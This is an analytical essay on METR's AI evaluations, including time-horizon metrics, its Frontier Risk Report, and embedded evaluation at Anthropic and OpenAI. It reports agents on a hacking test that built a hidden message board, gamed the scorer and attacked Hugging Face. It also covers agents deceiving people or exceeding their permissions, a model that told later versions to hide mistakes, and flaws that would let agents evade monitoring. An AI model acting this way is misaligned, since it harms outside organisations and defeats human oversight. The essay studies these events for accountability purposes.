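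To calculate it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it relies on experts' estimates instead. It then runs each model six times on every task. Finally, it fits an S-shaped logistic curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of human task time, so going from one minute to two counts as much as from one hour to two.

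Suppose METR fits the following curve for some model:

log-odds of success = 6 − log₂(minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are zero when the two chances are equal, at a log₂(minutes) of 6, so the 50% horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. So log₂(minutes) is 6 − 1.39, or 4.61, and the 80% horizon is about 24.5 minutes. The 99% horizon would be only 2.6 minutes.

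A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of someone new to the project, like a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would often be quicker.

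Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, argues that we can learn nothing about reliability from a graph that requires only 50% success (Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*). He is right that nobody would hire a programmer who failed half the time. But the objection matters less for the trend. If the steepness of the curve stays the same, the 80% horizon remains a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and doubles just as often, so a stricter standard would delay any forecast by a constant amount. METR reports that the two trends have been very similar. It doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

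### How people use the chart

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The chart of this trend is a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a synthesis of research on AI capabilities and risks, according to Fox's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Wall Street investors watch it for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called the chart the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

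Those extrapolations are very sensitive to the growth rate. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Five more doublings would bring it to about 170 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. That would take about two years and eight months at the long-run rate of one doubling every 196 days, but less than 15 months at the 89-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since 2024.

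Forecasters choose between these rates partly by judgement. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post responding to the January figures, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but said the current pace suggested a median of three years until artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. METR's data can't show whether that forecast is right, because the time horizon covers mainly three technical fields and the forecast is about a much wider range of work.

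Wide use can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Epoch AI, for example, takes its time horizon figures directly from METR. A policymaker who finds the same numbers in Epoch's database, an international report and a bank's research note may be seeing results from only one set of tests.

### Why METR distrusts its newest values

The uncertainty grows with the horizon. The first five rows below are METR's estimates from January 2026, before METR corrected a statistical mistake that March. The last row comes from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

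| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans nearly four doublings. At the pace METR estimated for the period since 2023, one doubling every 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress. METR's David Rein described the measurement as "extremely noisy", and the width of the interval supports that description.

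The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. To find the point where a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. If a model solves almost every task, METR has too few failures to locate that point and has to guess. In January only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. Human testers had completed five of those, so METR relied on estimated times for the other 26.

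The choice of tasks also affects older results. When METR revised its task set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the original GPT-4 fell by 35%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new set is better.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its chart, with a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable. It then spent months building harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. The rest of the title says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

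The update includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's staff found none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. The tests of judgement are a useful addition, but their results depend on the scorer's taste, a problem the original measure largely avoided.

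In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the larger problem is that the chart doesn't describe real work. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google that show AI completing much shorter tasks than the benchmark implies. He writes that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. That comparison covers only a few months, and figures on everyday use also depend on which tasks staff choose to give to AI. But METR agrees with much of his criticism. It describes its own tasks as "cleaner" than paid work and has found that models do worse on messier ones.

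### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

METR had already produced some of the best-known evidence against taking benchmarks at face value. In early 2025 it ran a randomised controlled trial with 16 experienced developers, who completed 246 tasks on open-source software projects they already worked on. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the tasks it suited best, which would have confused the effect of the tools with the difficulty of the tasks.

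METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers believed that AI was making them faster.

METR then tried to reconcile this with its rising time horizons. It ran an AI agent, a model that can take a series of actions by itself, on a few of the tasks from the trial. The agent's code often passed all automated tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Much of a programmer's work goes into things these tests don't check, such as whether colleagues can read and maintain the code.

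The trial studied only experienced developers working on code they knew well, who have less to gain from AI than newcomers do, and METR described the result as a snapshot of early-2025 tools. A follow-up involved around 40 developers and had covered about 300 tasks by late 2025, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025).

METR (2026) reported that by February 2026 newer models seemed to speed developers up materially, but that the trial could no longer measure by how much. Some developers declined to take part, or held back particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. If a developer withholds every task on which AI would halve the time and submits only those on which it makes no difference, the trial will show no effect. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its data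 suggested. Many developers had also begun running several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR advises scepticism about the size of that gain. Its earlier trial is a good reason for scepticism, because the developers in it felt faster than they were.

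The trial is useful evidence about METR itself. Many people in AI safety expect rapid progress, and METR's time horizons had encouraged that expectation. METR published and widely publicised a result that went against it, then changed its view when newer data pointed the other way. But METR needed no company's permission to run the trial or publish the result, so the trial can't show how METR behaves when it has bad news about a company that controls its access to models.

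### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, was a better test. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Earlier evaluations usually covered one model shortly before its release. METR had argued since January 2025 that this was inadequate, because a model can be dangerous while a company is still using it only internally. The new report therefore assessed the companies' own use of AI agents between 16 February and 16 March.

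Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of the reasoning a model writes before answering. Each also supplied private information about the models' capabilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided what private information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

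METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running by themselves without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity, and concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment. They lacked the means to make one very robust, for example by hiding a large one from an active investigation or surviving a determined attempt to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

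According to METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026*, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents doing anything egregious to gain long-term power.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. This gave METR more editorial independence than it had under some earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluation reports for review and approval. As a courtesy, METR showed participants a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments.

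The companies kept other forms of control. Any of them could have left without public notice until it approved the use of its private information. They could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that some interesting supporting details had been removed without a note.

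Letting companies withdraw without the public knowing they had ever joined is the most serious of these concessions. A company with something alarming to hide would have had the strongest reason to leave, and readers can't tell whether the four named companies were the only ones to start. The option also gave the companies that stayed some bargaining power, since METR knew they might leave if it pushed too hard over a redaction.

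METR acknowledges that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this influenced both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions along the way. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

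Some of this is ordinary editing, since a careful author would drop a weak and irrelevant claim about anyone. But METR doesn't say that it dropped weak flattering claims as readily. The lack of comparisons also hurts people outside the industry. A legislator who learns that agents at four companies could plausibly go rogue in a small way can't tell which company most needs to improve, and no company has much reason to fear being identified as the worst.

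The admission helps in reading the report because it shows that METR was under pressure to soften its criticism of the companies. Its conclusion that small rogue deployments were plausible is more credible because METR reached it despite that pressure. Its reassuring conclusion, that agents couldn't make such deployments robust, deserves more caution because missing details would be more likely to weaken it. METR also has a bias toward finding risks. It exists because its founder and donors worry about losing control of AI, and finding nothing to worry about would have weakened the case for funding it.

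One reader commented on METR's newsletter that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR's record largely supports this. In autumn 2026, METR listed 22 published assessments and labeled 19 of them as partnerships. It did the other three, all of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, without company involvement.

METR stands by its conclusions but says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability" and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Its progress report for supporters calls the project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far, but leaves out the silent exit and the concessions over redactions, which the original report includes.

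### Responsible scaling policies

METR has also helped design the rules that companies set for themselves. In September 2023, while still part of ARC, it published a post describing the basic components of responsible scaling policies and explaining why it found them promising. Under such a policy, a company ties its safeguards to what its models can do. It might promise that once a model can do a certain amount of AI research unaided, the company won't train a stronger one until it has better protection against theft.

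METR says that it prototyped this approach and that many developers have since adopted policies based on it. By December 2025 it had analysed twelve published policies, which share elements such as capability thresholds and security for the files that contain a model. It still advises companies on writing such policies.

METR is an advocate in the ordinary sense, because it argued publicly for a particular policy and helped companies adopt it. It also replied to at least five US government consultations between June 2023 and March 2025, on matters such as what AI developers should report to the government. Neither activity was lobbying in the legal sense. METR's president, Chris Painter, has since given written testimony to the Senate.

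In its advocacy, METR mostly asks companies to measure what their models can do, share more of what they find and let outsiders check. It can defend these demands from its own experience of testing, without first persuading anyone that AI development should stop. Its Frontier Risk Report recommends that the whole industry adopt periodic third-party assessment, which is the service METR provides. METR charges no fees, but wider adoption would still bring it influence, access and probably donations.

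METR has a less obvious conflict of interest when it reviews a company's risk assessments after advising on the policy behind them. Financial auditors generally avoid checking systems they helped design, because a harsh verdict would reflect on their own advice. Refusing company money does not address this conflict. METR could reduce it by having one team advise a company and another review it, or by leaving some reviews to evaluators who had no part in the policy.

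People who want binding law could also object that voluntary policies let companies look responsible and give legislators an excuse to wait. METR was frank about how much the policies depended on unfinished science. In 2024, when governments and companies were planning to rely on safety tests, Painter told Time, "The evals are not ready." Thresholds don't protect anyone if tests can't detect when a model has crossed them, and in November 2026 METR was still struggling to measure the most capable models.

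## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026

METR used to work mostly from what companies chose to give it. In embedded evaluation, an outside evaluator works inside the company with access to its systems, documents or staff. This gives the evaluator a better chance of noticing something the company overlooked or chose not to disclose. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to allow embedded evaluation. By then, three outsiders had spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's AI agents had broken into another company.

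### Six days at OpenAI

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the assigned flaw. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat.

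OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal store. One agent found that it could create folders there and that others could read the names, so it used a folder name to ask for help. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board in less than a week. The agents soon worked out how to generate flags without breaking into anything, but wrongly believed that OpenAI's scorer would read their records and disqualify them. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for clues about the scorer.

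The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. OpenAI invited them for two days at the end of July, then for two more visits in August. On the first two visits they had about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, and on the last visit OpenAI gave them 1,196 records from a search for any use of the message board. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

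Many of the records ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart. In another case, an attacker had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking label. A different agent described this without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second agent asked to review the case partly excused the attacker because other agents had approved the change. METR says it can't rule out that its AI analysts lied.

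Mother Jones concluded from these admissions that the investigation was incomplete. That's fair, but the problem affects some findings more than others. The investigators could count messages, and they traced a random sample of 100 back to the agents that wrote them. Their account of what the agents were trying to achieve is less reliable, because it relies heavily on AI summaries that nobody could fully check.

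OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions that the investigators could cover. They couldn't examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's internal inquiry or OpenAI's planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks such an inquiry should establish, including which safeguards were active at the time. OpenAI had switched off one safeguard for the test, a filter for hacking requests, and the investigators also couldn't examine whether that filter would have stopped the attack.

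The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. METR also edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It admits knowing that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls. Cotra was blunter in a personal essay that week, Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

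METR and Redwood were running a second project at OpenAI at about the same time. Between 21 July and 11 August, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They found several new weaknesses, one of which could have let an agent hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

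Both projects found things that OpenAI's own staff had missed or hadn't published. They also depended on OpenAI's goodwill at every step, from the extra data to the computing power for the AI analysts. The monitoring pilot had stricter terms than the Hugging Face investigation.

### Promises in September

In early September, Anthropic announced an eight-week METR investigation into four incidents in which its models had hacked into other organisations' systems. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile account, notes that Anthropic offered METR as much time as it thought necessary.

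On 12 September, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down. He described embedded evaluation as a first step, since a promise to slow down is worth little if nobody can check it. He wanted every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models and training methods were producing AI that does what its developers intend. He named METR as an example and committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not other companies did.

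KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to follow Anthropic. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them.

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement with four measures, including independent evaluation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, it didn't specify how the evaluations should work. Each company therefore still had to negotiate terms with evaluators it had chosen itself.

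The evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in September, in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

### METR's ties to Anthropic

Amodei's essay brought METR far more public attention than its research had, and much of that attention was hostile. Two days later, in a viral post about Moskovitz's Anthropic shares, Bass (2026) argued that METR can't risk hurting Anthropic, because the organisations around METR depend on those shares, and that it is effectively "on Anthropic's payroll".

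Bass's evidence doesn't support that phrase. METR doesn't list Coefficient Giving among its supporters. It does list Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, which Infobae gives as examples, and all three would survive if Anthropic failed. His claim fits Redwood better, since Coefficient is one of Redwood's major funders.

Bass's theory is that alarming coverage of AI also helps Anthropic. If so, a reassuring METR report would protect the company's shares and an alarming one would advertise its models, so neither kind of report can test the theory. A better test would be whether METR treats Anthropic more gently than OpenAI over similar incidents. METR's investigation of the four Anthropic hacks should eventually help with that.

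Other critics focused on personal ties. According to The Blaze, the New York Post reported that METR grew out of an organisation led by Paul Christiano, who had lived with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. The Post also reported that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was close to the effective altruism movement as a student, and that its chief scientist and several other staff came from Oxford, which the Post treated as a hub of the movement. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, questioned METR's independence because of its links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

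Some of these ties matter much more than others. METR separated from Christiano's organisation in 2023, and an Oxford degree is very weak evidence of anyone's opinions. Current relationships between METR's staff and the people they assess are more important, and METR has disclosed some. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the critic SE Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from some of those companies.

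METR's funding rules address the concern about money, but METR has responded to the concern about friendships mainly by disclosing them. Gyges praises its candour but doesn't think disclosure is enough. He points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside, and he suspects the same standard would disqualify METR from evaluating Anthropic.

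Infobae notes that there is no evidence that METR follows Anthropic's instructions. Nobody in this dispute has identified a finding that METR softened for a friend, either. But auditors' rules forbid certain relationships even without proof of bias, because bias is hard to observe from outside. Readers can't tell from METR's general statement whether the people assigned to Anthropic are the ones with close friends there. For each engagement, METR could disclose whether anyone on the team has close friends at the company, and keep those who do off the team.

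### Negotiations and dismissals at OpenAI

The two companies took a stricter position on editorial control in private than in public. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

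Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. Leaks are a reasonable worry, but details of a model's training can be both a trade secret and the best evidence that the model is dangerous. If a company alone decides what counts as confidential, it could remove that evidence without rejecting any of the evaluator's conclusions.

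During these talks, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni says he also worked on the incident.

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, asking the company to keep working with outside researchers and warning that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor how its models reason. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he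 talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns, and promised to announce contracts with outside assessors within weeks. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces the statement. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't specify what the three fired researchers had done.

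An outsider can't tell which account is right. Korbak and Balesni know what OpenAI told them but can only infer its motive, and OpenAI claims to have evidence but won't share it. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's track record. That record is a reason for suspicion, but it isn't evidence about this case.

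The dismissals could damage embedded evaluation even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. Engineers at OpenAI know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with outside groups. They don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest response is to say as little as possible to evaluators.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

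On 14 October METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

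Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the six evaluators as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, although Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company generally tries to share architectural details that really matter, after internal approval. To reduce the risk of leaks, METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

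Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. These terms are much better than those METR had at OpenAI in the summer, and they come close to what Amodei promised.

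METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Like METR, evaluators in the middle tier can publish without Anthropic's approval, but they get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after that review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. A trial period makes sense for an evaluator that has never handled this kind of confidential information, but it also gives the evaluator a reason to please Anthropic until promoted to a higher tier.

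Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state and have legal powers over the bank, while METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it. Gyges considers this decisive. It is a serious weakness, but METR has some protection because ending the arrangement after so much publicity would embarrass Anthropic.

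Staffing is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some things unreviewed. John Strand, who runs another security firm, welcomed the arrangement as exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, because six people with good access can find serious problems, as two did in OpenAI's monitoring system, but if they find none, that is little evidence about the parts they had no time to examine.

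### OpenAI's four evaluators

OpenAI signed its agreements on 16 November with four research groups: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deceptive behaviour), Transluce and Goodfire. That same week, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems.

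METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to let it retest the monitoring system. Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR hasn't come true, but OpenAI acknowledges that the first assessment is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of its trained models.

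Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks more like contract work than evaluation. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A firm that might later sell itself to the company it assesses has a very large potential conflict of interest, even if it turned that company down once.

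Apollo's engagement is the most fully described. For four months a team of six will test four claims about "subversion", meaning a model covertly working against its developers' intentions:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and attempts to provoke subversion don't bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

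The first claim reflects an argument Apollo Research was already making, that outsiders should routinely assess how a company trained a model, including the intermediate versions, the rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs. Apollo thinks testing only the finished model isn't enough, because a model that has learned to scheme may also behave well in tests. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI found that the model had left instructions for later versions to hide mistakes and unwanted behaviour from users, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. An evaluator who saw only the final version could easily miss that history.

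Under its other conditions, Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

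The table compares Apollo's terms with those of the three METR engagements whose conditions are clearest. Redwood took part in the two summer projects.

| | Hugging Face investigation | Monitoring pilot at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | No fee; free use of OpenAI's models | No fee to METR | No fee to METR | Apollo's usual policy is to charge market rates |
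| Team | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Duration | 6 days over three visits | 3 weeks | Ongoing | 4 months |
| Systems | Records supplied by OpenAI | Internal code and documents | Similar to Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems; part of the source code |
| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Some technical staff | Encouraged to share as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; others only through OpenAI |
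| Internal messages | The agents' message board | None mentioned | Not on the list of exclusions | No access to staff chat |
| Redaction | Anything non-public except scope and terms | Sensitive information; evaluators can't reveal redactions independently | Narrow categories set in advance; METR can object publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Publication | Detailed report | Broad summary | METR's own assessments; no company veto | Two reports |

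### What employees tell Apollo

Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it's true or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it can't publish what the engineer said.

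There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees make mistakes, and a casual remark over lunch is poor evidence for a public accusation. An attestation also commits OpenAI to a claim that could embarrass it if it proved false. But Apollo may not have access to the logs that would confirm the engineer's story, and OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, technical difficulty or intellectual property. Readers who learn that OpenAI refused to attest to something won't know whether it was false, trivial or alarming.

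The rule could also expose the engineer, because when Apollo asks for an attestation, OpenAI learns what somebody told Apollo and may well guess who. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Only weeks after the dismissals, someone who wanted to report a problem in confidence would therefore have to do it with the company's knowledge.

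### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Many AI safety researchers thought the November terms fell well short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could see staff messages on Slack. Those messages matter because they show what employees worried about before they knew an evaluator was asking. Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

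Mother Jones criticised OpenAI for setting different terms for each group and for keeping the final say over much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. But he noticed that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the promise because it doesn't say what access evaluators should get.

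OpenAI responded that the groups had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for particular safety claims. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time. The company also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

That's a reasonable defence of a pilot, but Altman had promised the kind of access an employee has. An employee on a safety team can read another team's messages to follow up a hunch, or ask a colleague an awkward question, without requesting permission. Anthropic gives METR nearly that much freedom, so OpenAI can't easily argue that the promise was impossible to keep. It could argue that a narrow study with good evidence is more useful than six people with broad access, and Apollo's four claims are specific enough that its reports might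 support that argument.

### Should evaluators be paid?

Apollo Research and METR both want evaluators to be independent, but they disagree about whether companies should pay them. Apollo thinks evaluators should be paid fairly, and it generally asks companies for a market-rate fee. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four safeguards. Apollo won't accept fees that depend on the result, grants or investments that a company offers outside an evaluation contract, or work that would misrepresent its research. It also excludes employees with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company.

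METR refuses fees but accepts free use of companies' models, both for evaluations and for its own research. It used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone. Credits for an evaluation are more like reimbursed expenses than pay. Credits for METR's other research are closer to a grant, which Apollo's rules seem to forbid. Each group therefore allows something the other considers risky.

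Companies pay their own financial auditors, which shows that payment doesn't have to destroy independence. Fees also let evaluators hire enough people, which would help with Krell's objection, and depend less on donors whose wealth rises with AI shares. But the law requires large public companies to have an audit, so a company that dismisses a strict auditor has to find another. Auditors also follow common standards and rules on conflicts of interest, and can lose their licence for breaking them. Even so, some have approved the accounts of companies that were about to collapse.

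AI evaluators have none of those protections. If a company dislikes its evaluator, it can hire a more lenient one or none, and a group that needs the next contract to pay its staff will feel that pressure more than METR does. So refusing payment is probably safer for now, at least for a small group that can raise enough from donors. That policy would be hard to extend to evaluations of every frontier company, because few donors want to pay to inspect firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

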